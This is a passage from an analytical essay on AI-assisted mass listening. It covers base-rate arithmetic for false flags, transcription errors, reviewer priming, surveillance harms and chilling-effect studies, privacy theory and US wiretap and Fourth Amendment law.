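9,999,900 × 0.001 = about 10,000 innocent ones.

Of the 10,090 conversations flagged, 90 are flagged correctly, so precision is 0.9 percent and reviewers get 111 false alarms for every real one. Many people would expect far higher precision from software that is right about 99.9 percent of innocent conversations, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by epicenter.works, gives a similar case, in which a system with a 1 percent failure rate looks for 100 terrorists in a city of one million. It flags 99 of them, along with 9,999 law-abiding people.

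### The same people again and again

Each resident has 3,650 conversations a year. If every innocent one carried the same independent risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year would be

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ = 97 percent.

Critics of surveillance have made this assumption of independence before. In an open letter to Congress about a data-mining programme, a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery considered software that misclassified 0.1 percent of records. It said that running the software monthly on everyone in the United States could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) replied in *Information Awareness* that the software would probably repeat many of its mistakes each month, so the yearly total could be up to ten times too high.

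Transcription errors are spread very unevenly among speakers. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) found that error rates for the thirteen British men described earlier ranged from 3 to 32 percent, although all the recordings were good. One man accounted for about 30 percent of the errors. He spoke fast, articulated loosely and often repeated or broke off words. The man with the fewest errors spoke almost as fast but very clearly. Accent seems to explain another speaker's high error rate, but no single feature predicted the results for the whole group.

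Different software might not help Matthew much. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) compared two models that read lips rather than sound, and nine of the ten people with the worst results on one model were also among the ten with the worst results on the other.

Some people, such as pest controllers who discuss poison, would attract false flags because of what they talk about rather than because of garbled transcripts. If a tenth of the residents attracted nine-tenths of the false flags, about 40 percent of the city would get at least one in a year, rather than 97 percent. But each person in that tenth would get about 33, which an analyst could easily mistake for a pattern of suspicious behaviour.

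### Rare plots and common opinions

Now suppose that the agency is looking for criticism of the government and that 5 percent of conversations contain some. The same software would correctly flag 450,000 conversations a day and wrongly flag 9,500, so its precision would rise from 0.9 to 98 percent.

| False-positive rate | Precision when looking for plots | Precision when looking for criticism |
|---|---|---|
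| 5% | 0.02% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 99.8% |
| 0.001% | 47% | 99.98% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is probably too optimistic in a search for criticism, since people often disagree about what counts. But even at 5 percent, about half the flags would be right, because critical opinions are common. Plots are so rare that a search for them at the same rate would produce more than 5,000 false alarms for each correct flag.

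Floyd Rudmin, a psychologist at the University of Tromsø, made this argument about the NSA in *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation* (2006), assuming 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans. If the NSA detected 40 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of everyone else, only 1.3 percent of the people flagged would be terrorists. With 90 percent detection and a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent, the share would still be only 23 percent. Rudmin then considered the 30 percent of voters who, according to a poll, wanted President George W. Bush impeached. Software looking for them could have a much higher false-positive rate, 1 percent, and still be right about roughly 97 percent of the people it flagged.

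Schneier (2006), in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, reprinted the calculations for terrorists and agreed that the surveillance was useless for finding them but useful for monitoring political opposition. Several of his readers rightly objected to Rudmin's claim that 50 percent precision was no better than flipping a coin. Flipping a coin for each American would select a group with the same tiny share of terrorists as the whole population, whereas half the people on the NSA's list would be terrorists. One reader thought even 1 percent precision would be useful, because the agency would have to look at only 100 people to find one terrorist. That depends on what looking involves, since a second glance at a transcript does little harm but dawn raids on the other 99 households would do a great deal.

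The available evidence from real searches for terrorists is discouraging. The New York Times reported that computers in an NSA eavesdropping programme produced thousands of tips a month, and Schneier writes in *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return* that every one was a false alarm. In 2008 the US National Research Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", as quoted in The Noisy Channel's *NRC report data mining won't find the terrorists* (2008). Both predate today's language models, which may well have lower error rates, but terrorist plots would be just as rare.

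### From a wrong word to a flag

Some false alarms would come from transcription errors. Harrington and colleagues give "gum" transcribed as "gun" as an example of an error that matters. If each resident speaks for two hours a day, the city produces about 16 billion words daily. If the software gets 10 percent of them wrong, and one wrong word in a million makes a harmless sentence sound threatening, there would be 1,600 false alarms a day, or about 18 for each plot detected. The one in a million is only a guess, but such errors would have to be rarer than that before an agency could ignore them.

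A language model given the whole conversation may detect the error in "chewing a gun". It is less likely to detect a wrong name or pronoun in an otherwise sensible sentence. Such errors do more damage when the agency uses one conversation to find others. If the recogniser writes "Joe" when Tom mentions Jo, the next search may return calls by an uninvolved Joe. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) describes errors growing in this way in systems that answer spoken questions by searching in several steps. In its Nigerian recordings, wrong names often occurred in questions that the recogniser had also garbled badly.

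Transcription errors can also remove the words that would have revealed a plot, so poor sound tends to lower the detection rate as well as raise the false-positive rate.

### What reviewers hear

The usual safeguard is to have a person check each flag against the recording. But reading the transcript first influences what the reviewer hears, an effect psychologists call priming.

Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, tested whether people hear words that have been suggested to them, using one minute of a poor covert recording from a real murder trial. Seventy-six native English speakers first wrote down what they could hear. Only one wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up to vaguely fit some of the sounds. She then asked 37 of the listeners to find the phrase in the recording. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other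 12 thought they did.

The suggestion also affected what people heard in another part of the recording, where the share who wrote the word "bank" rose from 3 percent to 37 percent. The remaining 39 listeners looked for "At the start we made a pact", an inaccurate phrase from the police transcript that had helped to convict the defendant. Nobody had heard it unprompted, but 11 of them now located it where the police had put it.

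Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) played 50 students an emergency call that included four seconds of heavy breathing. A police officer had thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing, but experts for both the prosecution and the defence had rejected his version. None of the students heard the phrase at first. About half accepted it once the researchers suggested it, and most of those were confident. In the group that was given this suggestion first, all but one of the students who accepted it changed their minds when the researchers then suggested "I can't breathe".

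A speech recogniser can write words for a passage that even trained phoneticians cannot make out. A reviewer who reads those words while listening may hear them too, and sincerely report that the recording confirms the transcript. The flag itself may make this worse, because a label such as "possible plot" gives the reviewer some background. *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (2014) found that knowing the background to a case could make listeners much more willing to accept an inaccurate police transcript.

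These experiments used very poor recordings, but reviewers miss errors in clear ones too. Harrington and colleagues report a pilot study in which fewer than half the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, despite good sound. They also warn that people may check less carefully once they regard a system as broadly accurate. Users of Justice Transcribe, a British tool that summarises probation meetings, may verify only the summary and not the transcript.

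Reliance on machine output is a wider problem in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee software and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect. In the example city, reviewers might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real alarm after a hundred false ones in a row.

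An agency could reduce priming by having reviewers write down what they hear before they see the transcript or the reason for the flag. This would take longer, and it would not always establish what was said, since the unprompted transcripts in Fraser's experiment differed widely. But it would show the reviewer that the recording was unclear.

### Screening in stages

Defenders of mass screening reply that no sensible agency would treat a single flag as a verdict. It would check the flagged conversations again, perhaps against travel or purchase records. Suppose this second stage keeps 90 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 81 of the 90 real cases and 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9 to 45 percent.

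A second stage works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second language model reads the same faulty transcript and clears only half the innocent conversations, 5,000 remain flagged and precision is still below 2 percent. Independent evidence therefore helps much more than a second reading of the same transcript.

The European Union has tried staged screening on air passengers. Software compares their booking details with police databases and set criteria, and officials check the matches by hand. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 percent of passengers, and officials passed on 0.11 percent of all passengers to the authorities, according to a letter from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), a body of EU privacy regulators. Officials therefore cleared about four in five of the flagged passengers. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says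 EU’s highest court* puts the share of wrong matches at five in six.

Using passenger numbers for 2018, the EDPB estimated that these rates meant 5.5 million people flagged in a year. The manual check removed most of the mistakes by clearing 4.4 million of them, but just over a million were still passed on. The 13 case studies offered as evidence of success did not satisfy the EDPB, which blamed many of the false matches on missing birth dates. An official can resolve those by checking a passport, but monitoring speech raises questions that no document can settle, such as whether a caller was joking.

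The EU's highest court accepted the screening but said its appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An adviser to the court had said that such a check is effective only if people can understand how the software reached its result, according to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*. A language model can quote the words behind a flag, but any errors in the transcript will carry over into the quotation.

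### Ranking and connections

Jensen and colleagues made the most developed technical case against the simple calculation. They argued that real software would score each person instead of giving a yes or no, so an agency could investigate the people with the highest scores first and stop when it ran out of investigators.

If scores follow bell curves, as in their simulation, ranking helps a great deal. Software that finds 90 percent of plots with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent could use a stricter threshold and wrongly flag only 0.001 percent of innocent conversations. Each day it would then flag 54 of the 100 plot conversations and 100 innocent ones, a precision of 35 percent, and miss the other 46 plot conversations. Real scores may separate plots from innocent conversations less well than bell curves do at the top of the list, where a tasteless joke can score as high as a real threat.

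Jensen and colleagues also used connections between people. They simulated 1,000 groups of five, of which about 2 percent were guilty, gave every person a score, and then averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. An innocent person with a high score usually had innocent contacts with low ones, so the average fell, while the guilty tended to be linked to one another. The averaged scores separated guilty from innocent better than the individual scores did at every threshold.

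The researchers stressed that the model was very simple and did not show that a real system would work. It also assumes that 2 percent of people are guilty, far more than the one in 10,000 that they called an extremely high estimate for potential terrorists. Looking at people's connections barely helps to identify someone who acts alone. It can also lead to more mistaken flags if innocent friends share a dialect, slang or sense of humour that the software misreads, because averaging their scores then reinforces the error.

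The researchers also tried collecting information about connections only for the 2 percent of people with the highest first scores and those near them in the network. This was somewhat less accurate, but the system needed complete records on only about 10 percent of the population, which would still be 100,000 people in the example city.

An agency can also raise the base rate by monitoring only people it already has reason to suspect. Suppose it monitors 1,000 such people, and 50 of their 10,000 daily conversations concern a plot. The same software would correctly flag 45 conversations and wrongly flag 10, a precision of 82 percent. But this is ordinary targeted surveillance, which does not require monitoring the other 999,000 residents.

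### When false alarms cost the agency nothing

The base-rate argument shows that mass listening is an inefficient way to find plotters. This inefficiency restrains an agency only if false alarms harm the agency itself, for example through wasted staff time, a case that collapses in court or a public scandal. Rudmin recognised this limitation, arguing that the numbers of innocent people in American prison camps and on no-fly lists showed that the authorities were not bothered by mistaken identifications.

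Where a vague suspicion is enough for an arrest, as Israeli sources said of the West Bank, a wrong flag can be used to justify an arrest as easily as a correct one. An officer who already has someone in mind needs only one flag on that person, and does not need to know which of the city's 10,090 daily flags are correct. Even when errors cluster, a large part of the population could be flagged at least once within a year.

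## What harm does mass listening do, and what good is claimed for it?

Mass listening can harm people even when the software makes no mistakes. Revealing a true secret can do more damage than reporting a false one, and some of the harm requires only that people believe somebody may be listening. The table shows, for each of the main harms, who would have to hold the recordings or transcripts and how accurate the analysis would have to be.

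| Harm | Who needs to hold the speech | Does the analysis have to be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of secrets | Anyone who can forward or publish it, including a thief | No, because a genuine recording needs no analysis |
| Blackmail | An official, employee or hacker who can approach the victim | Only enough to find candidates, whom the blackmailer can check |
| Selective punishment | An authority that can arrest, fine or dismiss people | No, if a pretext is enough |
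| Suppression of unions or protest | An employer or government with power over the members | Yes, to find the organisers, but not to frighten the rest |
| Discrimination | Anyone who decides on jobs, loans, insurance or visas | No, since a wrong guess can also cost someone a job |
| Stalking | A partner, relative or employer with access to one account | No, because one person can listen to another's recordings |
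| Self-censorship | Nobody, provided people believe that somebody does | No |

The easiest harm to cause is the exposure of private conversations. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes problems caused by meeting assistants that record sensitive conversations and pass them on, and quotes Joe Lazzarotti, a lawyer who increasingly advises companies on them. Wearable recorders carry a similar risk. In *Black Mirror?* (2026), a study of online comments about AI devices that record daily life, one commenter warned, "You lose it and now someone has your whole life."

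A whole city makes too many calls for people to search them all for blackmail material. A language model could list the people who have mentioned debts or affairs, and a blackmailer could then check the recordings, losing only a few minutes on each wrong entry. The former Unit 8200 soldiers who testified about looking for such material did it without language models, so AI would make an existing abuse easier.

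Investigations usually start with an offence and look for the person who committed it. An official with access to everyone's conversations can punish selectively by starting with a person and looking for an offence, because most people sometimes break a minor rule or say something that sounds bad out of context. An Israeli officer said the army does this in the West Bank. Even if the offence is real, it is unfair to search only the conversations of people the official dislikes.

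*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) explains how governments can also use the recordings to suppress protest. People in a dictatorship hide their opinions, so the government doesn't know who opposes it, and mass repression can make it look weak. Surveillance helps it choose whom to punish and whom to win over with favours. Choosing well requires fairly accurate analysis, but the arrests also deter people who believe the government can hear them, whether or not it can.

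Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) argues that deterrence is often the real aim of surveillance. It quotes Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, who predicted that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior". The remark is evidence of what one supplier expects surveillance to do, but weaker evidence of what governments intend.

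Private individuals need far less data to monitor someone than a government does. An employer with one nanny can simply play a smart speaker's recordings, and so can a jealous partner who knows the password to a shared account. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports what domestic workers in Britain thought of the smart devices in their employers' homes. Some had found voice recordings of earlier workers stored on a smart speaker, which made them more aware of how little control they had over recordings of themselves. Workers who had to check the conversations children had with AI also felt pressure to behave correctly in front of the devices.

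### How much do people hold back?

Most research on chilling effects concerns what people read and type. The best-known study, *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), used Snowden's disclosures of June 2013 as a natural experiment. It counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, all on subjects from a US government list of terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb". Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

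A fall in the average could come from a decline that had already begun, so Penney fitted a model that separates a sudden change from a trend:

views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 if after the disclosures, otherwise 0) + d × (months since the disclosures).

Here c measures the sudden change and d the change in trend. The model showed an immediate drop in views of more than 30 percent. Two wars in Gaza had caused huge jumps in views of the article on Hamas, and without that article the drop was about 24 percent. The remaining articles had been gaining about 41,000 views each month before the disclosures and lost about 26,000 each month afterwards.

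Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15 percent in June 2013, so the disclosures could explain about 10 points of the drop. Penney's best evidence is a comparison with 25 articles about security agencies and related subjects, which people had less reason to fear reading. Views of those articles did not change significantly, while views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26 percent.

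The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only desktop views of the articles he studied, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices, so they could keep growing even if readers of every kind of article were switching to phones at the same rate.

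Traffic figures also can't show why people stopped reading. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles about terrorism, so part of the drop in June may have been a return to normal. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, an extract from his later book, Penney claims that surveillance chilled tens of millions of people, maybe more. His page counts can't support that number, because they don't identify readers and the 48 articles lost fewer than a million views in the initial drop.

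Other traffic studies found smaller or briefer effects. According to Penney, Marthews and Tucker found a 5 percent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and Preibusch found that people's efforts to protect their privacy soon faded.

Experiments can establish cause because researchers choose at random whom to remind of surveillance. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes an early one. Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the NSA monitors the internet, then showed all of them a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. The reminder made people less willing to give an opinion when they thought most others disagreed with them. The effect appeared mainly in people who considered the surveillance justified.

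Karpa ran a much larger test in Kazakhstan, where the government has monitored internet traffic and imprisoned critics. In November 2023 he gave 5,025 people one of three texts before a survey: a reminder that the government might see what they did online, a promise that encryption protected their answers, or a neutral text. The reminder lowered the response rate to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and only 0.9 among the rest. Karpa attributes this difference to better-informed people knowing which subjects are dangerous. The promise of encryption had no detectable effect, possibly because people did not believe it.

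*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks. Every three days, each participant received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Both mentioned data collection seven times out of ten, at random. For example, one version of an article covered new abortion bans in American states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. The researchers told participants that the study was about reading news online.

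After the versions about data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale, about half the usual gap between men and women. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for the subject fell by 13 percent, enough to lower a 70 percent chance to about 67 percent. The odds that they would disclose a personal fact fell by 23 percent.

Participants who happened to get more reminders over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing facts. This was a weak test of whether the effect builds up, because most people received a similar number of reminders.

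Several other studies found little or no self-censorship. One, cited by Festic and colleagues, examined more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages from before and after a law against online hate speech. The share of comments that disappeared rose slightly, but the overall number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found no direct effect of the national security law on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear led them to protect their privacy better and take part in politics more. In an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students, teaching them about data collection did not make them hold back.

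These experiments measure how a reminder of surveillance affects people who already know about it. Even without a reminder, the Swiss participants gave an average of 3.7 out of 5 to statements such as "My every move is watched online". A small effect could therefore mean that surveillance barely inhibits people, or that they changed their habits years ago.

In a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users cited by Festic and colleagues, between 20 and 45 percent said they held back in various online activities. One in six writers said they had curbed what they wrote, according to a PEN America survey reported by The Intercept (2016). But people don't always know why they avoided a subject, and those who worry most about surveillance may be the most willing to answer such surveys.

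### Talking near a recorder

There is much less evidence on speech. *I, Robot?* (2025) is one researcher's account of keeping a text log of their own everyday talk, as part of work on personalised AI speaking aids. Within two weeks the researcher was avoiding certain words, and found that office chat and late-night talks with a friend felt different because the log would preserve them. The researcher held back even though nobody hostile was reading the log, but one person's experience can't show how common this is.

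Psychologists who record volunteers have found much less self-consciousness. Many use the Electronically Activated Recorder, a device or phone app that records short snippets of sound without the wearer knowing when. Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, cite earlier research in which few wearers found it obtrusive or failed to wear it as asked. According to *Cross-species conversations* (2026), a study of how people talk to their pets, wearers stop being conscious of the recorder within two hours. Cameras seem to have a limited effect too. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (2026) combined studies of people filmed for research. Participants reported being aware of the camera 48 percent of the time and changing their behaviour 15 percent of the time.

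People who are used to a recorder may still become cautious when the conversation turns private. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* (2025) describes a hospital study in which a patient and his wife began to talk quietly after the doctor left the room. She then looked towards the camera and hushed him. Research volunteers also have less to fear than the callers in a police archive, because researchers promise confidentiality and can't arrest anyone. *Evaluating Users' Experiences of a Child Multimodal Wearable Device* (2024) found that some parents who were wary of recording at home stopped worrying once the study's coordinator explained the details, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to do.

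Studies of smart speaker owners may miss the people who worry most. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 people with smart speakers and 17 without, and many of those without either saw no use for one or did not trust the companies. Forgetting about a microphone may also leave people worse off, because they go on saying things that the archive will keep.

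### Does a machine invade privacy?

In 2005 Richard Posner, an American judge, argued that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by sifting through messages, because it isn't sentient. He thought sifting even protects privacy, because it keeps intelligence officers from reading most messages. The philosopher Kevin Macnish has defended a similar position with the example of a diary left in a café. If a stranger picks it up but doesn't read it, the owner has lost control of it and has reason to worry, though the stranger has learned nothing. On this view, Nadia and Tom, the friends from the earlier example, keep their privacy if software transcribes their call and nobody ever reads the transcript.

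Language models make this position harder to apply. An officer can ask a model whether Tom has ever criticised the government, receive the answer "no", and learn something about hundreds of calls without opening any of them. A supporter of Macnish's view can reply that reading the answer counts as access. But software could also refuse Tom a permit because of something he said, and he would then suffer the consequences of exposure without any official learning what he said.

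Others hold that the power to search is itself the harm. After Snowden's disclosures, the historian Quentin Skinner argued that people lose liberty when someone can read their emails at will, whether or not that person does so. The idea comes from republican political theory, which uses the example of a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave has to stay on good terms with him. People who talk near an agency's microphones may likewise avoid annoying the agency, even if it has never searched for them.

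One objection is that landlords with spare keys and telephone engineers can also intrude, yet few people feel enslaved by them. Republicans answer that it matters whether anyone can stop or punish an abuse. A tenant can sue a landlord who walks in uninvited, but an agency that searches a secret archive may face no consequences.

Part of this dispute is about the word "privacy", since both sides can agree that an unchecked archive is dangerous. But it also affects what should be restricted. If the harm begins when a person looks, an agency could record everyone and restrict the searches, but if the power to search is the harm, recording and storage must be restricted too. Posner's argument is fairly convincing for a call that software deletes immediately, but much less so for an archive that officials can search years later, under a different government and for a different purpose.

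People don't seem to find machine listening reassuring, at least when it's used to judge them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In one, students proposed ideas for a theme park in a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", an account the researchers had set up for the study, monitored them. After three minutes, all the groups heard that they weren't producing enough ideas. Students who thought AI was watching criticised the monitoring more and performed worse on the next task.

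In the other experiments, people also felt less free under AI monitoring, though the gap shrank when they believed the monitoring was meant to help them improve. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect software to misread behaviour that another human would understand. They also cite research in which people accepted tracking more readily when the results went only to software. Such findings show how people feel about monitoring they know about, so they can't settle whether a machine invades the privacy of someone who never learns of it.

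### Working out what nobody said

A more fatalistic argument is that cheap analysis will undermine privacy whatever the rules. Microphones and cameras record more, and software processes more of the recordings and draws conclusions that once took an expert. If a woman stops ordering wine, asks her sister about morning sickness and moves a skiing holiday, a model with all three conversations could guess that she is pregnant, even though she has told nobody. Removing names may not help much. The journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably identify her as the author of text she had never published, and transcripts also preserve a person's habits of phrasing.

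A rule against collecting one kind of information therefore does little if other kinds reveal the same fact. On this argument, governments will build the systems anyway, for purposes few people want to oppose, such as preventing terrorism, and will then find other uses for them. If so, societies mainly have to decide how to treat what the systems reveal. They can tolerate it, act against it, or agree to ignore it, as discrimination laws require employers to ignore race even when it is obvious. They can also watch the people who run the systems and punish abuse.

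Greater openness has sometimes done good. Americans became more accepting of gay people partly because so many learned that they had gay friends or relatives. But many of those friends and relatives had chosen when to tell people, and exposure is far more dangerous in countries that punish homosexuality.

The argument also overstates what software can infer. In a 2018 study, a program correctly guessed people's sexual orientation from dating photographs about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for humans. But half of the people in the test were gay. If 5 percent of a population were gay and the program were right about 80 percent of both gay and straight people, only 17 percent of those it labelled gay would be gay. Critics also attributed much of the program's success to grooming and style. Such software can still harm people it wrongly labels gay, but it reveals fewer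 secrets than the argument suggests.

It also understates how much rules about recording matter. Software can't infer anything from a conversation that no microphone captured, and it has much less to work with if companies delete recordings promptly. The prediction that governments will build these systems regardless is political, and public opposition can sometimes stop one, as it did when Flock withdrew its distress detector.

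### Attacks, emergencies and better behaviour

Defenders of bulk surveillance most often say that it prevents terrorism, and official reviews have reached different conclusions about whether it does. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American watchdog, found no case in which the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The records listed numbers and times but contained no speech.

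David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, was much more favourable in 2016. He studied several British powers, including bulk interception, which collects the content of messages and calls and is aimed mainly at communications abroad. After examining about 60 case studies and secret documents, he concluded that bulk interception had proved useful and that the alternatives were often slower or more dangerous. The intelligence agencies supplied the cases, and he was not asked to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

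The two reviews are compatible because they covered different programmes. Anderson's findings are good evidence that stored communications can help an agency, especially one that already has a lead. They are weaker evidence that transcribing a whole population's conversations would uncover plots, which neither review tested. Newer software could do better than the systems of 2016, but to show this, an agency will have to disclose results, at least to an independent reviewer with security clearance.

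Prison officials could test Securus's claim that AI makes prisons safer. They could introduce the software in some prisons before others and compare assaults, overdoses and smuggling. They would also need to measure any harm, such as prisoners phoning their families less.

Monitoring may also improve behaviour. *Big brother* (2024) reviews research in which people who thought someone was watching gave more to others and were less likely to steal, cheat or drop litter. This is the most direct support for Ellison's prediction. But monitoring can't discourage only bad behaviour, because the same wish to protect one's reputation could also keep someone from joining a strike.

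Some people hope that recordings will protect them in private disputes. Commenters in *Black Mirror?* called wearable recorders "anti-gaslighting tech", meaning that a partner could no longer deny having said something. A recording could help a victim of abuse whom nobody believes, but it could also help an abuser who controls the device and chooses which conversations to play back.

A study by the meeting-assistant company Read AI, reported in Fortune, found that junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded office meetings, and women spoke 9 percent more than men. This is some evidence against the idea that recording silences less powerful people. But Read AI sells the recorder, and the figures don't show how much the same people would have said without it.

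One argument for mass listening is that software might detect a cry for help that nobody hears. The closest evidence is about cameras at places where people often attempt suicide. *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations* (2025) suggests that visible surveillance may deter some attempts by making people expect someone to intervene. It also cites reports of people who avoided the cameras or went elsewhere, so a fall in deaths at one site would not prove that the cameras saved lives.

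Emergency help also requires much less data than a search for plots. A device in the home of an elderly person who lives alone could listen for a fall or a shout, call for help, and delete everything else within seconds. The owner could choose to have it and could turn it off when visitors came.

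## Is it legal?

American and European law generally forbid recording a whole population's private conversations. American law sets far fewer limits on analysing recordings that someone already holds, and AI has made this analysis cheap. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

| Who | Intercepted calls | Recordings made for another purpose | Ambient audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Legal with a judge's order, or if someone on the call agrees | Usually legal if the police obtained them lawfully | A hidden microphone in a private place needs an order; talk that any passer-by could hear usually doesn't |
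| Intelligence agencies | Legal with a court order for each target, or under Section 702 for foreigners abroad | Usually legal, under rules that the agencies mostly write themselves | Much as for police at home, with few limits on recording foreigners abroad |
| Companies | Legal with the consent of one person or everyone, depending on the state | Depends on state law and on what the company promised | The same consent rules apply |
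| Private persons | Legal for their own calls, though some states require everyone's consent | Usually legal if the recording was | Legal for conversations they take part in, with the same exception |

### Wiretaps and consent

The main federal statute is the Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986. The act makes it a crime to use a device to intercept a call, a message or a private spoken conversation, or to knowingly use the contents of an illegal interception. Victims can sue, and a court can award $10,000 to someone who can't prove any loss.

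Police who want a wiretap have to convince a judge that a particular person is probably committing one of the serious crimes on a list, and that the wiretap will probably pick up conversations about it. They must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, though a judge can extend it. No judge could lawfully approve a wiretap on everyone in the example city of one million people, because the police would lack this evidence for nearly all of them.

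Officers also have to avoid recording irrelevant conversation as far as they can, traditionally by switching off the recorder when the talk moves to unrelated subjects. If the speakers use a foreign language or a code and no translator is available, officers may record first and remove the irrelevant parts later. Translation software weakens the reason for this exception. But police could also argue that software should do all the sorting afterwards, which would mean recording everything.

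Under federal law, anyone who takes part in a conversation may record it or let someone else record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. This rule is called one-party consent. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require the consent of everyone in a private conversation. If Tom records his call with Nadia without her consent, he breaks no federal law, but if Nadia is in California she may be able to sue him for $5,000. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the state's rule applied to a brokerage that recorded calls with California clients from its Georgia office.

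For ambient audio, the Wiretap Act protects speakers who reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting them. This covers friends talking in a kitchen but probably not an argument on a crowded bus. Someone wearing a Bee wristband at dinner is part of the conversation and can consent to the recording. If the wearer leaves the wristband on the table and walks away, nobody still talking has consented. Apple's Siri Recap first checks whether the wearer is taking part. This roughly matches the federal rule but may not be enough in a state that requires everyone's consent.

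### Lawsuits over note-takers and call analysis

Several recent lawsuits depend on whether a software company counts as its customer's tool or as an outsider listening in. A customer who records a call with a tape recorder has not let anyone else listen, because the recorder's maker doesn't hear the call. A company that receives the call on its own servers is more like a stranger listening on an extension line, especially if it can use the recording for its own purposes.

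In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's call-centre software had transcribed and analysed their calls without permission. A federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed in February 2025. She reasoned that Google could count as an outsider under the state's wiretap law if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI, whether or not it did so. Other judges have asked whether the company providing the software actually used the calls. The difference matters because nearly every cloud service can use what it stores, but many promise in their contracts not to.

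Meeting assistants raise the same problem. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter.ai account, sued the transcription company because another participant's Otter assistant had recorded him in a video meeting. He claimed that Otter had also used the conversation to train its software. In December 2025 a participant in another online meeting sued Fireflies.AI under an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, which is required for speaker recognition. These are allegations, and the companies may be able to show that they had consent or did not do what the plaintiffs say.

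Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case about its voice assistant. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

These claims depend mostly on whether people consented, so a company can often avoid them by announcing that AI will record and analyse the call. The announcement is fairer than secrecy but does not reduce the monitoring. A prisoner who hears that the prison is recording a call and talks anyway has usually consented legally.

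### Searching what the police already have

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by companies or neighbours. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents needed a warrant to attach a microphone to the outside of a public phone booth. Judges have since asked whether the speaker expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

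People who confide in someone take the risk that the listener will repeat what they said, and in 1971 the Court applied this principle to an informer who wore a hidden transmitter. Under the same reasoning, police officers can generally record their own conversations with body cameras.

The Supreme Court has given more protection to some digital records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant before the government could make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Both cases concerned how the government obtains information, so they don't settle what it may do with information it already has.

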